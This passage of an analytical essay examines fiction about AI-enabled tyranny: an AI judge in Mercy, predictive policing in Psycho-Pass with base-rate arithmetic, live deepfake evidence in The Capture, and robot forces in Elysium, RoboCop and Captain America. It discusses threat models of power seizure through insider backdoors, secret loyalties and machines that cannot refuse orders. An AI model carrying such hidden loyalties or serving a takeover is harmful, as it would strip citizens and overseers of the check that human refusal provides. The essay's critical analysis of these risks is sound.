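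In Timur Bekmambetov's *Mercy* (2026), an AI estimates the probability that someone has already committed a crime, rather than predicting a future one. Los Angeles in 2029 has so much violent crime that the city has opened the Mercy Capital Court, where an AI judge, Maddox, tries the accused. Detective Chris Raven, who campaigned for the court, is tried there for murdering his wife. There is blood on his clothes, and a doorbell camera recorded him at the house shortly before she died. Maddox puts the probability of his guilt at 97.5 per cent. Raven has ninety minutes to argue it down to 92, or a blast of sound will kill him. During that time he can search phones, cameras and files from all over the city.

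*Mercy* lets a number stand in for a verdict, as stories about rule by prediction do with a forecast. It is not strictly one of those stories, because its court needs a past offence. The law in the film forbids an AI to take a human life, and the city gets round this with a timer that Maddox does not control. Maddox can unlock the chair if the number falls far enough before the timer runs out. A defendant who says and does nothing will die without anyone having to order an execution.

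Under these rules, the court would kill innocent people even if its probabilities of guilt were accurate. If it tried 400 defendants, each with a 97.5 per cent probability of guilt, about ten would be innocent. If each probability were just above 92 per cent, about 32 would be innocent. Walker-Werth notes in *Mercy, Directed by Timur Bekmambetov* that the film does not make clear how Maddox arrives at the figure.

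The search clears Raven. It also shows that the first man the court executed, David Webb, was on the phone to his brother at the time of the murder he was convicted of. Raven's police partner, Jaq Diallo, had taken the phone out of evidence and thrown it in a river because she wanted the first AI verdict to be guilty, to prove that the system worked.

Critics disagree about whether the film endorses such a court. Mendelson, in *'Mercy' Review*, regards it as partly an advertisement for AI that would please big companies. He complains that Raven doesn't ask the questions most people would in his position, and seems to keep supporting the programme while admitting that the chair is a death trap. Walker-Werth thinks the many reviewers who call the film pro-AI have missed its point. On his reading, Maddox lacks the intuition that Raven has, and the story shows that no society should leave a person's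 life to a single judge, whatever its crime rate. He argues that the accused must be able to answer to other people, in a process that outsiders can examine. Exibart's *Mercy*, an essay in an Italian arts magazine, also treats the film as a warning. It cites Cesare Beccaria's 1764 argument that a mistaken death sentence cannot be remedied, and asks when people will start to question the verdicts of an algorithm that allows no appeal.

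The plot supports both sides. Webb is dead, and Raven survives only because Maddox restarts in time after a truck hits the building. Raven also has police officers to follow up his ideas outside, which few defendants would. But mass surveillance saves him, Maddox becomes his ally, and a corrupt human commits the worst injustice. Raven's closing remark that people and AIs both make mistakes spreads the blame so evenly that the court receives little of it. The charge of endorsement therefore seems fair about the ending, though not about the first hour.

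Walker-Werth's two objections to Maddox are not equally strong. A better AI might overcome the objection that Maddox lacks intuition, but not the objection that one judge decides in a closed room.

### If the forecasts are right

These stories contain an argument against rule by prediction that applies even when the forecasts are correct.

A correct forecast does not by itself take away anyone's freedom. A woman who knows her brother well can predict that he will refuse a bribe, and he still chooses to refuse it. The problem arises when someone acts on the forecast. If the police arrest a man before he kills, he does not kill, so on a strict view the forecast was false. The police must mean that he would have killed if nobody had interfered. But someone could also interfere by talking to him, warning the victim or taking away his gun. In *Psycho-Pass*, Akane lowers a woman's score from the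 level at which police may kill her just by calming her. Anyone who knows enough to forecast the act knows of a moment when a smaller step could prevent it, so the forecast alone cannot justify killing people or detaining them for life.

Police do not need rule by prediction when there is no time for kind words, since they may already use force against an attack in progress. A better defence of Sibyl is that every society acts on forecasts. Judges refuse bail, doctors isolate infectious patients, and insurers charge young drivers more. These examples defeat any blanket objection to acting on forecasts. But such measures are tolerable because the patient goes home when the infection clears, the driver gets older, and the defendant will have a trial, while Caleb had no way to outgrow his forecast.

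Freedom also matters when the system assigns people to careers, though the harm is harder to see. Suppose Sibyl chooses a career for a young man and he is happy in it, as forecast. He has lost the chance to try something else and fail, and he will never know whether he would have liked it more. Siddiqui, following an earlier study by Daniel Hourigan, concedes that this society is hard to call an ordinary dystopia, because people have plenty of consumer freedom and seem happy. Makishima despises that happiness. A viewer can find him repellent and still ask whether people would have agreed to give up choice for happiness if they had known who was choosing for them.

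Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Siddiqui points out that some latent criminals in *Psycho-Pass* commit crimes because they believe they have nothing left to lose. Invented figures show why this effect would never show up in the system's results. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people with a certain record would turn to crime if employers treated them like anyone else, and 15 in 100 would if nobody hired them. The system forecasts 15, employers turn all of them away, and 15 later offend. The forecast looks perfect, but its holder caused two-thirds of the crime. The only way to discover the lower figure is to pick some of these people at random, hide their scores from employers and wait, and a holder with a reputation for accuracy has little reason to try. Successful help makes the system look less accurate, since a man who is given a job because he was forecast to offend, and then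 stays out of trouble, counts as an error.

People also cannot appeal against a forecast. A man accused of a past burglary can show that he was elsewhere, but he has no alibi for a crime he is predicted to commit next year. He could challenge the method, but Sibyl's workings are secret and Caleb never knew he had a file. In *Mercy*, the accused can argue, and Raven wins because his case concerns a past event that left traces.

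Accuracy doesn't settle what the people who control a system should use it to predict. Even if Rehoboam in *Westworld* were right about every outlier, Serac alone would still have chosen what counted as a danger to the world. A ruling party might use the same sort of system to predict who will join a strike or vote for somebody else, and accurate predictions would then be worse for the public than poor ones.

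### If the forecasts are wrong

Clements notes that in *Psycho-Pass* dangerous people such as Makishima are mistakenly classed as normal, and innocent people as having criminal tendencies. He connects the series with scepticism about statistical tests in Japan, where people often mock school examinations. False alarms can outnumber correct identifications even in a system with high measured accuracy, as false matches can in a search of a large collection of faces.

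Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 would commit a murder in the coming year unless stopped. A scanner picks out 99 per cent of these future killers and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everybody else. All the figures are invented, and the scanner is far more accurate than anything that exists.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would kill | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
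| Would not kill | 999,900 | 98,990,100 | 99,990,000 |
| Total | 1,009,800 | 98,990,200 | 100,000,000 |

The police now have about a million people to deal with, and fewer than one in a hundred of them would have killed anybody. The other 999,900 are false alarms. In general, the share of flagged people who really would commit the act is

share = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the proportion of the population who would do it, s is the proportion of those people whom the scanner catches, and f is the proportion of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. When b is tiny, even a small f produces more false alarms than there are real cases. For half of the flagged people to be future killers, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000, which is a hundred times better than the imaginary one.

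The same scanner would work well for predicting something common. If one adult in five were going to miss a loan payment, about 96 per cent of the people it flagged would do so. The accuracy a company claims when it sorts borrowers therefore doesn't show how well the same method would predict murder, and rare, serious crimes are the ones that tempt governments to punish people in advance.

If a second scan of everyone made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the false alarms to about 10,000 and keep almost as many real future killers on the list. But these mistakes usually have a lasting cause. The kidnapped woman in *Psycho-Pass* would have failed a second scan too, because she was still terrified.

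Another problem with real systems is the records they learn from. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the ABA Journal that arrest and complaint data show where the police have been rather than where crime happens. A system that learns from those data will send officers back to the same streets, where they will find more crime to record. MacDonald answers that Geolitica uses only reports of crimes that an officer has confirmed. That removes rumours, but the data still omit crimes that nobody reports. An executive at SoundThinking told the same magazine that people do not report about 80 per cent of gunfire, though the figure needs some caution because his company sells gunshot detectors. Lee compares Sibyl both with PredPol and with COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether an offender will offend again. COMPAS is the better comparison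 because it scores people, while PredPol scored places.

Once the holder punishes people in advance, the mistakes also become impossible to count. Bank records eventually showed that Angela Lipps had been in Tennessee, so her case became a known error. If the police detain all million people on the list, few of them will commit murder, and the government can cite that as proof that the scanner works. No later event will separate the 9,900 who would have killed from the 999,900 who would not. If Kogami had shot the kidnapped woman, even a coroner could not have shown whether the scanner was wrong about her, because her score really was at the killing level when he took aim.

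If nearly everyone on a scanner's list of suspects is innocent, a cabal could add a few hundred names to it without corrupting or understanding the scanner. A journalist on the list could protest that she had never meant to hurt anybody, but this would not set her apart, because almost everyone else on it could say the same.

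## AI that fabricates evidence and news

A cabal that can add names to a list of suspects may still have to convince a court, an editor or the voters that those people are guilty. Surveillance helps with this only if the suspects have done something wrong, but a cabal with an AI that fabricates pictures and sound can frame anyone.

Whoever controls such AI can also use it to excuse their own acts. Police who have shot an unarmed protester can produce fake footage of him holding a gun. Once people know that such footage exists, the guilty can also deny real evidence. In *Enemy of the State*, Dean's only protection is a genuine recording of the congressman's murder. Today Reynolds could call it a deepfake without having to forge anything.

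Surveillance makes forgery easier. An agency that has recorded a woman for years has footage of her face from many angles and recordings of her voice in many moods. It also knows which evenings she spent alone, so it can set a fabricated crime at a time when she has no alibi.

### Correction

*The Capture*, a BBC thriller created and written by Ben Chanan, began in 2019. It opens with the release from prison of Shaun Emery, a soldier convicted of murdering an unarmed insurgent in Afghanistan. His barrister, Hannah Roberts, wins his appeal by showing that the sound and picture in the helmet-camera footage do not match. That evening they kiss in the street and she catches a bus home, but the street camera shows him attacking and abducting her.

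Rachel Carey, a detective on loan from the police's Counter Terrorism Command, arrests Emery and at first believes the footage. Marcus Levy, a video engineer, tells Emery that nobody can alter live footage, but later works out for Carey how someone could. The forger delays the feed slightly and changes the pictures during the delay. A passing bus fills the frame and hides the join between the real scene and the false one. The council employee watching the monitor sees one continuous event and calls the police.

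The intelligence services call this practice Correction and use it to convict suspects. Carey's superiors Danny Hart and Gemma Garland run it in Britain with Frank Napier, the CIA's chief in London. They also use it to hide their own actions. When Napier's men take Emery to a house in Belgravia, doctored camera footage shows him at a different address, so the detectives Carey sends see only an empty street. Napier then shows Emery footage of a friend being tortured in the next room, but the footage is fake and the friend is unharmed.

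Roberts herself, not the agencies, made the footage of the attack on her, working with a group of lawyers and activists and a whistleblower on Napier's team. They planned to let a court try Emery for her murder, then reveal that she was alive and expose every conviction that rested on Correction. Napier guesses the plan and decides to make the faked murder real. His men find Roberts in hiding, she dies, and her body turns up in the boot of the car Emery is driving.

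Napier lets Emery spend time with his young daughter, films the visit and threatens to alter the film to show Emery abusing her unless he confesses. Emery pleads guilty to manslaughter. Patrick Flynn, a detective helping Carey, has found the real footage of Roberts boarding the bus, but the officials corrupt his copy before he can upload it. Washington plans to leak the idea of Correction as a conspiracy theory, so that anyone who describes it accurately will sound like a crank.

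In prison, Emery admits that he did murder the insurgent. The helmet-camera footage showed the truth, but his lawyers used a technical fault to make the court doubt it, and he went free. He is now in prison because nobody doubted a fake video.

### A true accusation with false pictures

Chanan got the idea around 2012, while interviewing counter-terrorism officials for a documentary. The officials sometimes had intelligence that a person was planning an attack but not enough evidence to convict. In Script Magazine's *Big Brother Messing With You*, he recalls imagining a way to turn that intelligence into evidence and asking, "Would it be morally wrong to reconstruct it?"

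Garland says it would not, because her unit fabricates footage only of events that occurred. She argues that the officials know the suspect is guilty but cannot prove it honestly. Because the film shows only what he did, she says, the jury reaches the right verdict and the public is safer than if he had gone free.

It is doubtful that the officials know. Intelligence consists of tips, intercepted calls and informers' reports, any of which can mislead. Suppose that they investigate 200 people, half of them guilty, and become convinced of the guilt of 90 of the guilty and 5 of the innocent. Correction then produces 95 films. The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when the accused is guilty than when he is innocent:

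strength = P(film | guilty) / P(film | innocent) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

A jury that takes the film for an ordinary recording will think it far stronger evidence than it is, because real footage almost never shows an innocent man committing a crime. It will therefore convict all 95. The film adds nothing to what the officials believed, and it keeps the jurors from seeing that this belief is all they have to go on. Chanan's original case is even harder to defend because the attack has not happened yet, so the officials would have to invent an event rather than reconstruct one.

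Officials may be unable to offer honest proof because it would expose an informer to revenge, or because their suspicion is weak. Officials who are already convinced will struggle to tell which. Looking for a witness or a phone record would help settle the matter, but a unit that can fake a video in an afternoon has little reason to look.

Even when the suspect is guilty, a fabricated film has to include details the officials don't know. An informer may report that one man stabbed another in an alley, but the film has to show who moved first and whether the victim was armed, and the sentence may depend on those details. Emery's case depended on whether a wounded man had a weapon. Napier has also already broken Garland's rule by the time she states it to Carey, having just used the threat of a film of child abuse that never took place. No court or minister was enforcing the rule.

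The easiest way to test the claim that a correct verdict wrongs nobody is to imagine the same film with a label. Prosecutors can show a jury an animation of a crime if they admit that it is an animation. The jury can then ask what evidence it is based on, and the defence can challenge that evidence. A label would make Correction harmless but also useless, because the officials would have to reveal the intelligence they wanted to hide. The unlabelled version works only because the defendant cannot challenge evidence he doesn't know about. An innocent defendant can say that the film is fake, but a guilty one can say the same, so the denial doesn't establish his innocence.

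Garland's strongest argument is that doing nothing can be worse. If a man is about to bomb a train, faking a film of him seems a minor wrong. But officials who are that sure of him can follow him, warn the railway or arrest him for something they can prove. A single desperate case also would not justify a permanent programme, which has to be kept secret. Napier's side kills Roberts and puts Levy in a coma to protect that secret. A defender could blame Napier rather than the method. But the films persuade only while people trust cameras, so everybody who learns the truth threatens every past conviction. The officials behind the Machine in *Person of Interest* also killed to keep it secret.

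The activists also used a false film to support a true accusation. Unlike Garland, they at least intended to confess at the end. But Emery had not agreed to stand trial for a murder that had not happened, and their film gave Napier his suspect.

### A minister who says the opposite

In the second series (2022), Carey has joined the unit that runs Correction to gather proof against it. The technique now works on faces and voices in live conversation. An assassin kills a Chinese dissident while the building's cameras show doors opening with nobody there. When Carey calls for help at a hospital, she hears her own voice on the police radio reporting that all is well.

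The main target is Isaac Turner, the security minister, who intends to stop the Chinese company XANDA from supplying facial recognition for Britain's borders. He gives a live interview by video link to *Newsnight*, a BBC current affairs programme, but viewers see a fake version of him endorse the company. The government could say that the interview was faked, but that would expose its own use of Correction, as Den of Geek's *The Capture May Feel Like Science-Fiction, But Real-Time Deepfake Tech is Here* explains. Officials invoke the Official Secrets Act to keep Turner quiet. He goes back on the programme to tell the truth, but while the presenter talks to the real Turner, viewers see a second fake, which also supports racial profiling.

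Den of Geek suggests that whoever controls such a double no longer has to blackmail politicians. But the real politician can still contradict it, so a conspiracy has to silence him or win him over. Gregory Knox runs Truro Analytics, a data company that combines deepfakes with psychological profiles drawn from billions of social media accounts. He tries to win Turner over by offering to make him prime minister. Turner, whose approval ratings have risen during the scandal, reluctantly accepts.

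The trail leading to China turns out to be false. Napier has been working with Knox, and the border contract goes to an American client of Truro. In return for protection, Knox gives Napier and Garland an algorithm that can predict dissent among three billion people. The agencies and the company now share this power, and each has a reason to keep quiet about the other.

Garland plans one more false interview to end Turner's career. Carey's allies seize control of it and make the false Turner denounce Knox, the technology companies and Correction. While a giant screen in Piccadilly Circus shows the interview, the real Turner steps out of a taxi beneath it, and cameras record him and the false Turner together.

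The Arts Desk's *The Capture, Series 2 finale, BBC One review* sees the people now scripting the double as being in the right, but raises a doubt about the real Turner, who had accepted Knox's help. Like Garland, Carey uses a false picture to make a true accusation. Her version has one advantage, which is that viewers don't have to trust the fake, because they can see the real Turner standing below it. He still had no say in the words, and in the third series (2026), in which an AI gives the orders, Carey fabricates footage of a real killing.

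### A platform owner and a broadcaster

In *The Capture*, fabrication serves a plan from the start, but in *Mountainhead* (2025), a satirical film that Jesse Armstrong wrote and directed for HBO, it begins as a by-product of a social network's new features. Four rich friends spend a weekend at a house in the Utah mountains. One of them, Venis "Ven" Parish, owns the network, Traam, and has rushed out features that let anyone make and spread convincing fakes. Violence breaks out around the world, and the friends follow it from the house.

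Traam's users, not Ven, decide which fakes to make, but only Ven can withdraw the tools. When the president asks him to limit them, he refuses. Jeff Abredazi's company, Bilter, makes AI that can tell real material from false, and he grows richer as the chaos spreads because more people need it. Ven wants to buy Bilter so that he can keep his features and avoid the blame.

Later, as governments falter, Ven and two of the others decide to speed up the collapse and put technologists like themselves in charge of the world. Jeff objects, and after two failed attempts to murder him, they trap him in a sauna and make him sign over Bilter. By the next morning they have lost interest in overthrowing governments.

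The joke is that these men are too incompetent to count as a serious cabal, but they are dangerous anyway, because the disorder they hoped to exploit already existed and they only had to leave a profitable product switched on. The sale would also put the forging tools and the means of detecting forgeries under one owner, who could then decide which videos the public should believe, a power that a more patient man than Ven could use.

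Edgar Wright's *The Running Man* (2025), from Stephen King's 1982 novel, makes it much clearer who holds power. A media company called the Network rules the United States and keeps a poor population quiet with violent game shows. Ben Richards, who cannot afford medicine for his daughter, enters one that pays a billion dollars to contestants who survive being hunted for thirty days. When he sends in a video denouncing the Network, it broadcasts a foul-mouthed deepfake of him instead. The mother of the activist hiding him believes the deepfake and throws him out.

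The Network changes its fakes to suit its needs. Dan Killian, the executive producer, first uses them to make the audience hate Richards. Later he wants to hire Richards as a hunter, so the Network wins him sympathy by showing the murder of his wife and child, who are both alive. When Richards refuses the job on live television and calls on viewers to hunt the executives, the Network sends his plane towards its headquarters. To excuse the attempt to kill him, it broadcasts a deepfake of him threatening to crash into the building, and the plane is shot down.

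Two things defeat the Network. Amelia Williams, a wealthy driver whom Richards takes hostage, believes its news until she sees a deepfake of herself. The plane's flight recorder also captures Richards's real conversations with Killian, and the recording's release starts a revolt. Amelia's change of mind is more convincing, because people know what they did not say, and the Network can fake only so many people before too many know its footage is false. The recording should have worked less well, because the Network could have called it another fake, and viewers who had learned how much footage was false would have had reason to agree.

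In both films, someone at the top of a company could stop the fabrication, unlike in stories such as the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, where an AI called the Entity forges sound and pictures for its own purposes.

### Live fakes in 2022 and since

When the second series of *The Capture* appeared, its central trick was well beyond what researchers could do. A researcher wrote in The Conversation that Virtual Maggie, a project to recreate the former prime minister Margaret Thatcher for a new drama, had not produced a deepfake fit for broadcast after months of work. High-definition results needed expensive hardware, long computing times and people to repair the faults by hand. A Russian deepfake released that year, which showed the Ukrainian president telling his troops to surrender, was visibly faulty.

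Forging live video is harder still. British television shows 25 frames a second, so a computer has to finish one every 40 milliseconds on average. If each frame took a full second, a minute of film would take 25 minutes. That would hardly matter for a clip to be posted the next day, but on a live feed the computer would fall behind at once. The delay in Levy's theory would hide the moment when the forgery starts, but it could not make up for a computer that was too slow.

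Software for swapping faces live existed in 2022. Den of Geek cites tests of one program, DeepFaceLive, in which turning the head to the side spoiled the illusion. It adds that people on video calls mostly face the camera, which makes forgery easier. Turner's first interview, by video link, was therefore more plausible than his second. A distant figure on a street camera might also be easier to fake than a politician in close-up, because there is less detail to get right. Either trick would still require someone to break into the feed and make sure that no other camera or bystander had recorded what really happened.

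By 2026 the quality of finished clips had improved a great deal. The political scientist Mearsheimer, in *My Fake AI Problem*, complains of fake videos of himself on YouTube, some so good that people who know him well don't notice. One reader was fooled for several minutes, until the voice slurred "Venezuela". In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake. This does not mean that half is meant to deceive people about politics.

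Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) mentions fake images of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, that spread after the United States had captured him. They resemble what Garland claims to make, false pictures of a true event. People who saw them learned that he had been captured but got a false idea of how it looked.

None of these cases involved replacing a speaker during a live broadcast. In November 2022 Telly Visions' *'The Capture's Ben Chanan Wants You To Question Every Screen You See* said that Correction did not exist yet, as far as anyone knew. The later examples show how good fakes had become, but they do not show that an intelligence service can do what Napier does, though a secret programme that worked would leave little public evidence.

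Chanan believes that real events have caught up with *The Capture*. He told Telly Visions' *‘The Capture’ Creator Answers Our Burning Season 3 Questions* that he did not know the word "deepfake" when he started, and that the third series took so long partly because he was "waiting for technology to catch up with the show". Stolworthy, writing in the *Independent* in March 2026, recalls that critics called the first series preposterous, and now considers the show the most prescient on television. Its star, Holliday Grainger, told him that people can now make deepfakes in their front rooms, without military specialists.

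Her remark also points to a change not foreseen in the early series. Correction depends on a few officials having a technique that almost nobody else knows about. Once anyone can make a fake, a jury has more reason to doubt the officials' film, so framing people becomes harder. It also becomes easier to deny true evidence, which helps whoever has the most to hide.

In March 2026, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted a video to prove he was alive after rumours spread that he was dead. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who said Netanyahu's need to prove that his image was not AI-generated showed that "the risk cuts both ways". A few months earlier, Citizen Lab had found that an Israeli-backed campaign was using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. A prisoner whose only proof of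 mistreatment is a phone recording cannot answer doubts by appearing in front of reporters the next day, as a prime minister can.

One response is to attach a history to each picture. The Conversation describes a system from Truepic and Qualcomm that stores this history in the image file, so that others can verify where the picture came from. It could help a court spot a street recording that someone altered after it was filmed. Somebody would still have to decide which cameras the court should trust, and a ruling party with that job could approve its own fakes and reject footage from a protester's phone.

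## Armed machines that replace soldiers and police

A ruling party can hold power even when nobody believes its footage, as long as its soldiers and police will use force for it. Controlling a country by force takes thousands of armed people at barracks, checkpoints and prisons, and any of them can refuse to shoot. Armed machines could replace most of these people.

### Why it matters that soldiers can refuse

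*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI by small steps, describes two ways security forces restrain a government. The government cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Automation weakens both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives much the same warning as Hibbard about robot armies, and adds that a dictator could automate the police too.

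Robots that run the same program are also likely to obey or refuse an order together. If a government orders a thousand soldiers to fire on a demonstration, and each separately has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, about a hundred will refuse and it is practically certain that at least one will. If it gives the order to a thousand robots whose shared program has a one-in-ten chance of rejecting it, the average is still a hundred refusals, but nine times in ten there will be none. The government can also test the program beforehand and change it if it rejects the order. Real soldiers watch one another when deciding, and officers pick the units most likely to obey, so soldiers are a weaker check on the government than this arithmetic suggests.

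Human soldiers and police are a poor safeguard in other ways too. Soldiers who could remove a tyrant could also remove an elected government, and police sometimes kill people without orders. José Padilha, the Brazilian director of the 2014 *RoboCop*, told Sciretta in *'RoboCop' Director José Padilha Fights For Smarter Stories In Hollywood* that more than 5,000 people had disappeared in Rio de Janeiro in two years and that he suspected the police of killing many of them. A robot with good rules and no temper might kill fewer people, but the public would then depend on whoever could change those rules.

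Padilha argued in that interview that a soldier or policeman, unlike a machine, can question an absurd order from the state. He added that armies and police forces that committed outrages first had to train their men to behave like machines. That training takes time and can fail.

### Hydra's gunships

Anthony and Joe Russo's *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) has both a man trained in this way and machines that would replace such men. Steve Rogers, a Second World War soldier who has woken in the present, works for the spy agency S.H.I.E.L.D. Its director, Nick Fury, shows him Project Insight, three flying warships linked to spy satellites, which will kill dangerous people before they can act. Fury begins to doubt the project and asks Alexander Pierce, a senior official, to delay it. Assassins then attack Fury.

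Rogers learns that Hydra, an organisation he fought in the war, has rebuilt itself inside the agency, where Pierce leads it. Its scientist Arnim Zola joined S.H.I.E.L.D. after the war, and his mind survives in an old computer. Hydra has stirred up disorder for decades to make people trade freedom for security. Zola has also written a data-mining algorithm that identifies anyone who threatens Hydra or is likely to later. The warships would find these people by satellite and shoot them in a single operation. TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia, puts the expected deaths in the tens of millions.

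Hydra plans to kill all its victims at once, so they would have no time to hide or organise, and Hydra would not have to persuade any police to arrest them. A government that arrests its opponents over several years needs a large police force, and every arrest warns the people still free. The campaign film *Slaughterbots* uses a similar idea, but with very small drones.

Insight would also pass an ordinary inspection, because the agency needs the same guns and satellites to kill threats to the public as Hydra needs to kill threats to itself. Only the list of targets differs, so an inspector would have to examine the list and ask how each name got on it.

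Most of the people who built and ran Insight didn't know whom it was for, and staff who see only their own part of an operation can't refuse the whole of it. Fury's habit of secrecy helped keep them ignorant. In an exchange that Movie Quotes and More transcribes, Rogers complains that Fury gave another agent a secret task during a rescue, and says that soldiers have to trust each other.

After Rogers broadcasts the truth to everyone in the agency's headquarters, a technician refuses to launch the ships. Brock Rumlow, a Hydra member who commands the counter-terrorism team, threatens him, and an agent whom Rogers knows as his neighbour Kate confronts Rumlow. He tells her she is on the wrong side, and she replies, according to IMDb, "That depends on where you're standing." Fighting breaks out and the ships take off anyway. The refusals gain a little time, which helps only because somebody is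 ready to use it.

Rogers and his friend Sam Wilson board the ships and replace the control chips, and a colleague on the ground makes the three vessels destroy each other. This works because the ships obey whoever supplies their chips, which is also why they were useful to Hydra. Meanwhile Hydra sends the Winter Soldier, an assassin it has repeatedly brainwashed and frozen since the war, to stop Rogers. He turns out to be Rogers's old friend Bucky Barnes. After decades of conditioning, Barnes still has some ability to refuse orders, which the ships never had. He hesitates when he could kill Rogers, then pulls him out of the river.

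### A coup by reboot in *Elysium*

Rumlow needed someone to launch the ships, but a coup in Neill Blomkamp's *Elysium* (2013) needs hardly anybody. In 2154, the rich live on a space station called Elysium, where machines cure any disease, while everyone else lives in poverty on a ruined Earth. Delacourt, the station's defence secretary, orders a hired killer named Kruger to shoot down shuttles carrying migrants. President Patel reprimands her and threatens to dismiss her.

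John Carlyle heads Armadyne, the company that designed and built Elysium. Delacourt promises him defence contracts for life if he writes a program that makes her president. It would reboot the station's central computer, which would then name her president, and the robots that guard the station would take her orders. Carlyle writes the program and stores it in his own brain.

Someone who wants to seize a government by force normally has to do several difficult things.

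- Recruit officers who command troops, without any of them reporting the plot.
- Get the troops to the important buildings and make sure that the ranks follow their officers.
- Capture or isolate the current leader, who would otherwise issue orders of his own.
- Convince other commanders, officials, courts and the public that the matter is settled, so that nobody organises a countercoup.

Delacourt's program replaces nearly all of this. She needs one accomplice and no troops, and she can leave Patel at his desk because the robots will ignore him. The film also leaves out persuasion, treating the presidency as only an entry in a database. Patel's ministers and the residents would surely ask why the robots now obeyed Delacourt. If they did not accept her as president, she would have to rule by robot from the first day, and it is unclear how long even an automated station could run if the people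 on it stopped cooperating.

The alliance behind the plot is more believable than the reboot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways to take over an automated army, and names both the companies that build it and people already in office as possible culprits. Carlyle, whose company builds the robots, knows how to get into the system, and Delacourt, who holds office, can pay him with public money.

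Their plan requires Delacourt to trust far fewer people than the hundreds an ordinary coup would involve, but it fails because of those few. Max, a dying worker from Armadyne, attacks Carlyle and copies the program from his brain, and Carlyle is killed. Delacourt sends Kruger to recover the copy, but he kills her and decides to use it himself.

Max finally lets Spider, a smuggler, load the program into the computer, although the transfer kills Max. The computer registers everyone on Earth as a citizen, so the robots can't arrest Spider, and medical ships leave to treat the sick. The result is far more just than the old order, but Spider and Max, as Delacourt had planned to do, changed the central computer without a vote on Elysium or on Earth. The robots would also obey anyone else who reprogrammed it.

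### RoboCop and the men he cannot arrest

In Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987), Detroit is close to collapse and has handed its police department to a company, Omni Consumer Products (OCP). OCP's senior president, Dick Jones, demonstrates ED-209, a robot meant to replace the police, and it kills a volunteer in the boardroom. A younger executive, Bob Morton, then wins support for a cyborg that OCP makes from the body of a murdered policeman, Alex Murphy.

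RoboCop is programmed to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. He also has a classified fourth directive, meant to stop him from acting against OCP's executives. He learns that Jones employs the gang leader who killed Murphy and that Jones ordered Morton's murder, but the directive disables him when he tries to arrest Jones.

The fourth directive is narrower than a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, built into an AI or a force, to obey someone other than its apparent master. The directive protects executives from arrest but does not make RoboCop work for Jones. He goes on enforcing the law against everyone else in public view, which makes the exception harder to suspect. The protected executives can still hire people to commit crimes for them, as Jones does.

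The exception also depends on a job title. When Jones takes OCP's chairman hostage, the chairman fires him, which allows RoboCop to shoot Jones. So the chairman decides who is above the law, just as the station's computer determines who is president in *Elysium*. If the chairman had been the murderer, his staff probably could not have fired him in time for RoboCop to stop him.

Human refusal does little good in *RoboCop*. The police obey OCP's order to attack RoboCop and badly damage him. Later they go on strike because OCP has underfunded and understaffed them, and violence overwhelms the city. A company in OCP's position would take this as an argument for ED-209, which will never strike. But RoboCop is about to kill the gang leader in revenge when his programmed directive to uphold the law stops him. A rule built into a machine can make it refuse, and in this scene the rule leads to a better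 choice than the man would have made.

In Padilha's RoboCop remake, the company OmniCorp sells robots for use abroad, but the Dreyfus Act bars them from American policing. The film opens with OmniCorp's robots scanning the eyes of random people in Tehran. According to the Portland Press Herald, people who refuse the scan can be executed. A television host shows this footage to argue for using the robots at home. When a robot kills a boy, the programme carries on as if nothing had happened.

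Padilha told Sciretta that the United States left Iraq because its soldiers were dying, and asked what would have happened if it had sent only robots. The wish to bring soldiers home restrains governments even when no soldier's conscience does. In the Tehran scene, the only deaths that might trouble the host's viewers are those of foreigners, and he can change the subject.

Raymond Sellars, OmniCorp's chief executive, gets round the ban by putting a man inside the machine. Murphy, who survives a car bomb with little of his body left, hesitates more than the robots do and performs worse in training. OmniCorp's scientist, Dennett Norton, therefore lets the software take over Murphy's actions, and later suppresses his emotions, even though the public accepts RoboCop because a human makes the decisions. The company can also switch him off remotely, and does so when he tries to arrest the corrupt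 chief of police. A rule that a person must be present would not have caught any of this, because an inspector would have had to check whether Murphy could still refuse.

Padilha told the South China Morning Post that automated violence is "the door to fascism". His film is less gloomy than that, because America still has a law that blocks Sellars and a president who can veto its repeal. Murphy shoots Sellars after overcoming, by force of will, the programming that protects executives, which no purely mechanical officer could do. Norton, who has turned against the company, then testifies, and the president vetoes the repeal.

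*Authoritarian Recursions* (2025), a paper on AI and control in education, warfare and public discourse, mentions *RoboCop* and *The Terminator* as visions of militarised AI that show how talk of automation can excuse authority. That description fits OCP and OmniCorp, which use crime to justify their products, better than it fits Skynet.

### Order 66

In the *Star Wars* film *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), an army of clones fights for the Galactic Republic under the Jedi, an order of warriors with supernatural powers. The clones are living soldiers, so the story is not strictly about AI. The head of the government, Chancellor Palpatine, is secretly a Sith lord, an enemy of the Jedi. When he sends out Order 66, clones on many planets shoot their Jedi generals. He then tells the Senate that the Jedi had plotted against the Republic and declares himself emperor, and the senators applaud. Unlike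 Delacourt, Palpatine gets his new title accepted by a legislature, though he already leads it.

*Revenge of the Sith* does not explain why the clones so readily kill Jedi they have fought beside for several years. Their makers bred them to obey, but obedient soldiers might have obeyed the Jedi. The animated series *The Clone Wars* later supplied a better reason, a chip in each clone's brain that forces him to carry out the order to kill the Jedi. The chip makes the clones seem less guilty, and it makes the army more frightening because someone foresaw that they might refuse and planned for it.

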